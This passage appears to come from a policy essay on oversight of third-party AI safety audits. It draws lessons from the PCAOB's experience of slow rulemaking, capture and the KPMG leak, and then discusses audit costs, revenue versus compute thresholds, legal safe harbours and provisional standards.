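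Financial audits influence companies because a listed company cannot file proper annual accounts without one, and investors notice a bad opinion at once. In Illinois, an AI developer that receives a damning audit can keep selling its model, though it may have to pay a fine if it broke a rule. In the EU, the Commission has the power to keep a model off the market, but an evaluator's conclusion does not by itself trigger that power.

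The PCAOB can be very slow. In 2010 it proposed a new rule on how auditors confirm a company's claims with outsiders such as banks, and it adopted one in 2023. The wait was tolerable in accounting because bank balances were much the same in kind in 2023 as in 2010. A similar board for AI would need to issue temporary rules within weeks and correct them later.

### Capture

The people best able to write a standard work, or used to work, for the companies it would bind or the firms that would sell the audits. California's working groups, the companies' meetings under the accord and any new board will all draw on this small group. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), which proposes eight conditions for effective assessment, warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Such a system could also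 miss the most important sources of risk, or the harms that affect people most.

Overseers can be vulnerable to leaks and political pressure, as the PCAOB has been. Some former PCAOB staff who had moved to KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors were about to review, and KPMG used them to improve its files. In 2019, KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty over this and over cheating in training exams. In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the provision did not survive in the Senate.

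Supporters of an AI overseer can reply that every known alternative is more vulnerable to capture. Without an overseer, the companies choose the auditor, the criteria and what to publish. An AI overseer could easily adapt the PCAOB's cap on accountants by limiting the number of board members with recent ties to developers or audit firms. It should publish drafts and comments so that outsiders can see who asked for a weaker clause. A fee on all large developers would pay for the overseer without making it dependent on any one of them. Capture would still be possible, but these measures would make it easier to notice.

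### Cost to smaller companies

Audits would cost the companies these laws cover a small share of their revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for the simplest frontier audit, about 0.1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Even two deeper audits a year at $1 million each would come to 0.4%. Desai warns, however, that assessments could become too expensive for smaller developers.

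The revenue threshold is a poor measure of which companies need an audit. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no product would have almost no revenue, so it could train one of the world's most capable models and remain exempt from both the Illinois audit and the federal one. A law could instead use the computing power that went into the model to decide who needs an audit. Revenue is a reasonable measure of who can afford one, so the law could use it only to decide who gets help paying.

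Small auditors have more reason to worry than small developers. A Big Four accounting firm can handle registration fees, insurance and licensing plans far more easily than a university group of eight people, though the group may be better at finding flaws in a model. The U.S. House of Representatives draft lets the center charge application and renewal fees. If these fees rose with the size of the applicant, specialists would pay less, and large firms could still hire them as subcontractors.

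### Legal protection for a company that passed

Legal protection for audited companies makes audits more attractive to them but also more dangerous to everyone else. As introduced in California's legislature in 2025, SB 813 would have let a developer cite a certificate from an approved body as a defense in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The idea has some merit, because courts know little about AI safety and a developer that has submitted to a demanding audit has arguably taken reasonable care. Companies would also volunteer for audits that no law yet requires.

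But the value of the protection doesn't depend on the quality of the audit. A careless company would look for the most lenient approved auditor, and an injured person would have to overcome a certificate based on three weeks of tests. Without a standard, a judge could not tell whether a certificate came from a rigorous audit or a lax one. A legislature that wants to offer protection should wait until an overseer has inspected some audits. Even then, the protection should not cover any fault that the company knew about or hid from the auditor. In the meantime, a court can treat an audit as one piece of evidence about how careful the company was.

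### Rules that harden too early

The remaining objection is that nobody knows enough to write these rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) stresses that building an evaluation that measures what its makers intend is still notoriously hard, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. If a legislature fixed today's tests in law, auditors could end up running them long after they had stopped revealing anything, and companies would have a strong incentive to prepare only for those tests.

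This objection, like the complaint by Manheim and colleagues about fixed standards, applies mainly to lists of tests and their pass marks. A legislature could already require auditors to disclose job offers, keep their files for five years and report what the company refused to show them. It could leave the tests to a body that reviews them every few months. The federal draft takes roughly this approach by making an auditor's licence depend on methods that keep pace with the technology.

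Delaying a standard also has risks. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, and the auditors will have to decide what counts as enough evidence, with or without guidance. If each firm settles that privately with its first client, later rules will have to replace practices that both sides find convenient. A short provisional standard in 2027, with an expiry date, would at least give auditors a specific proposal to dispute publicly.
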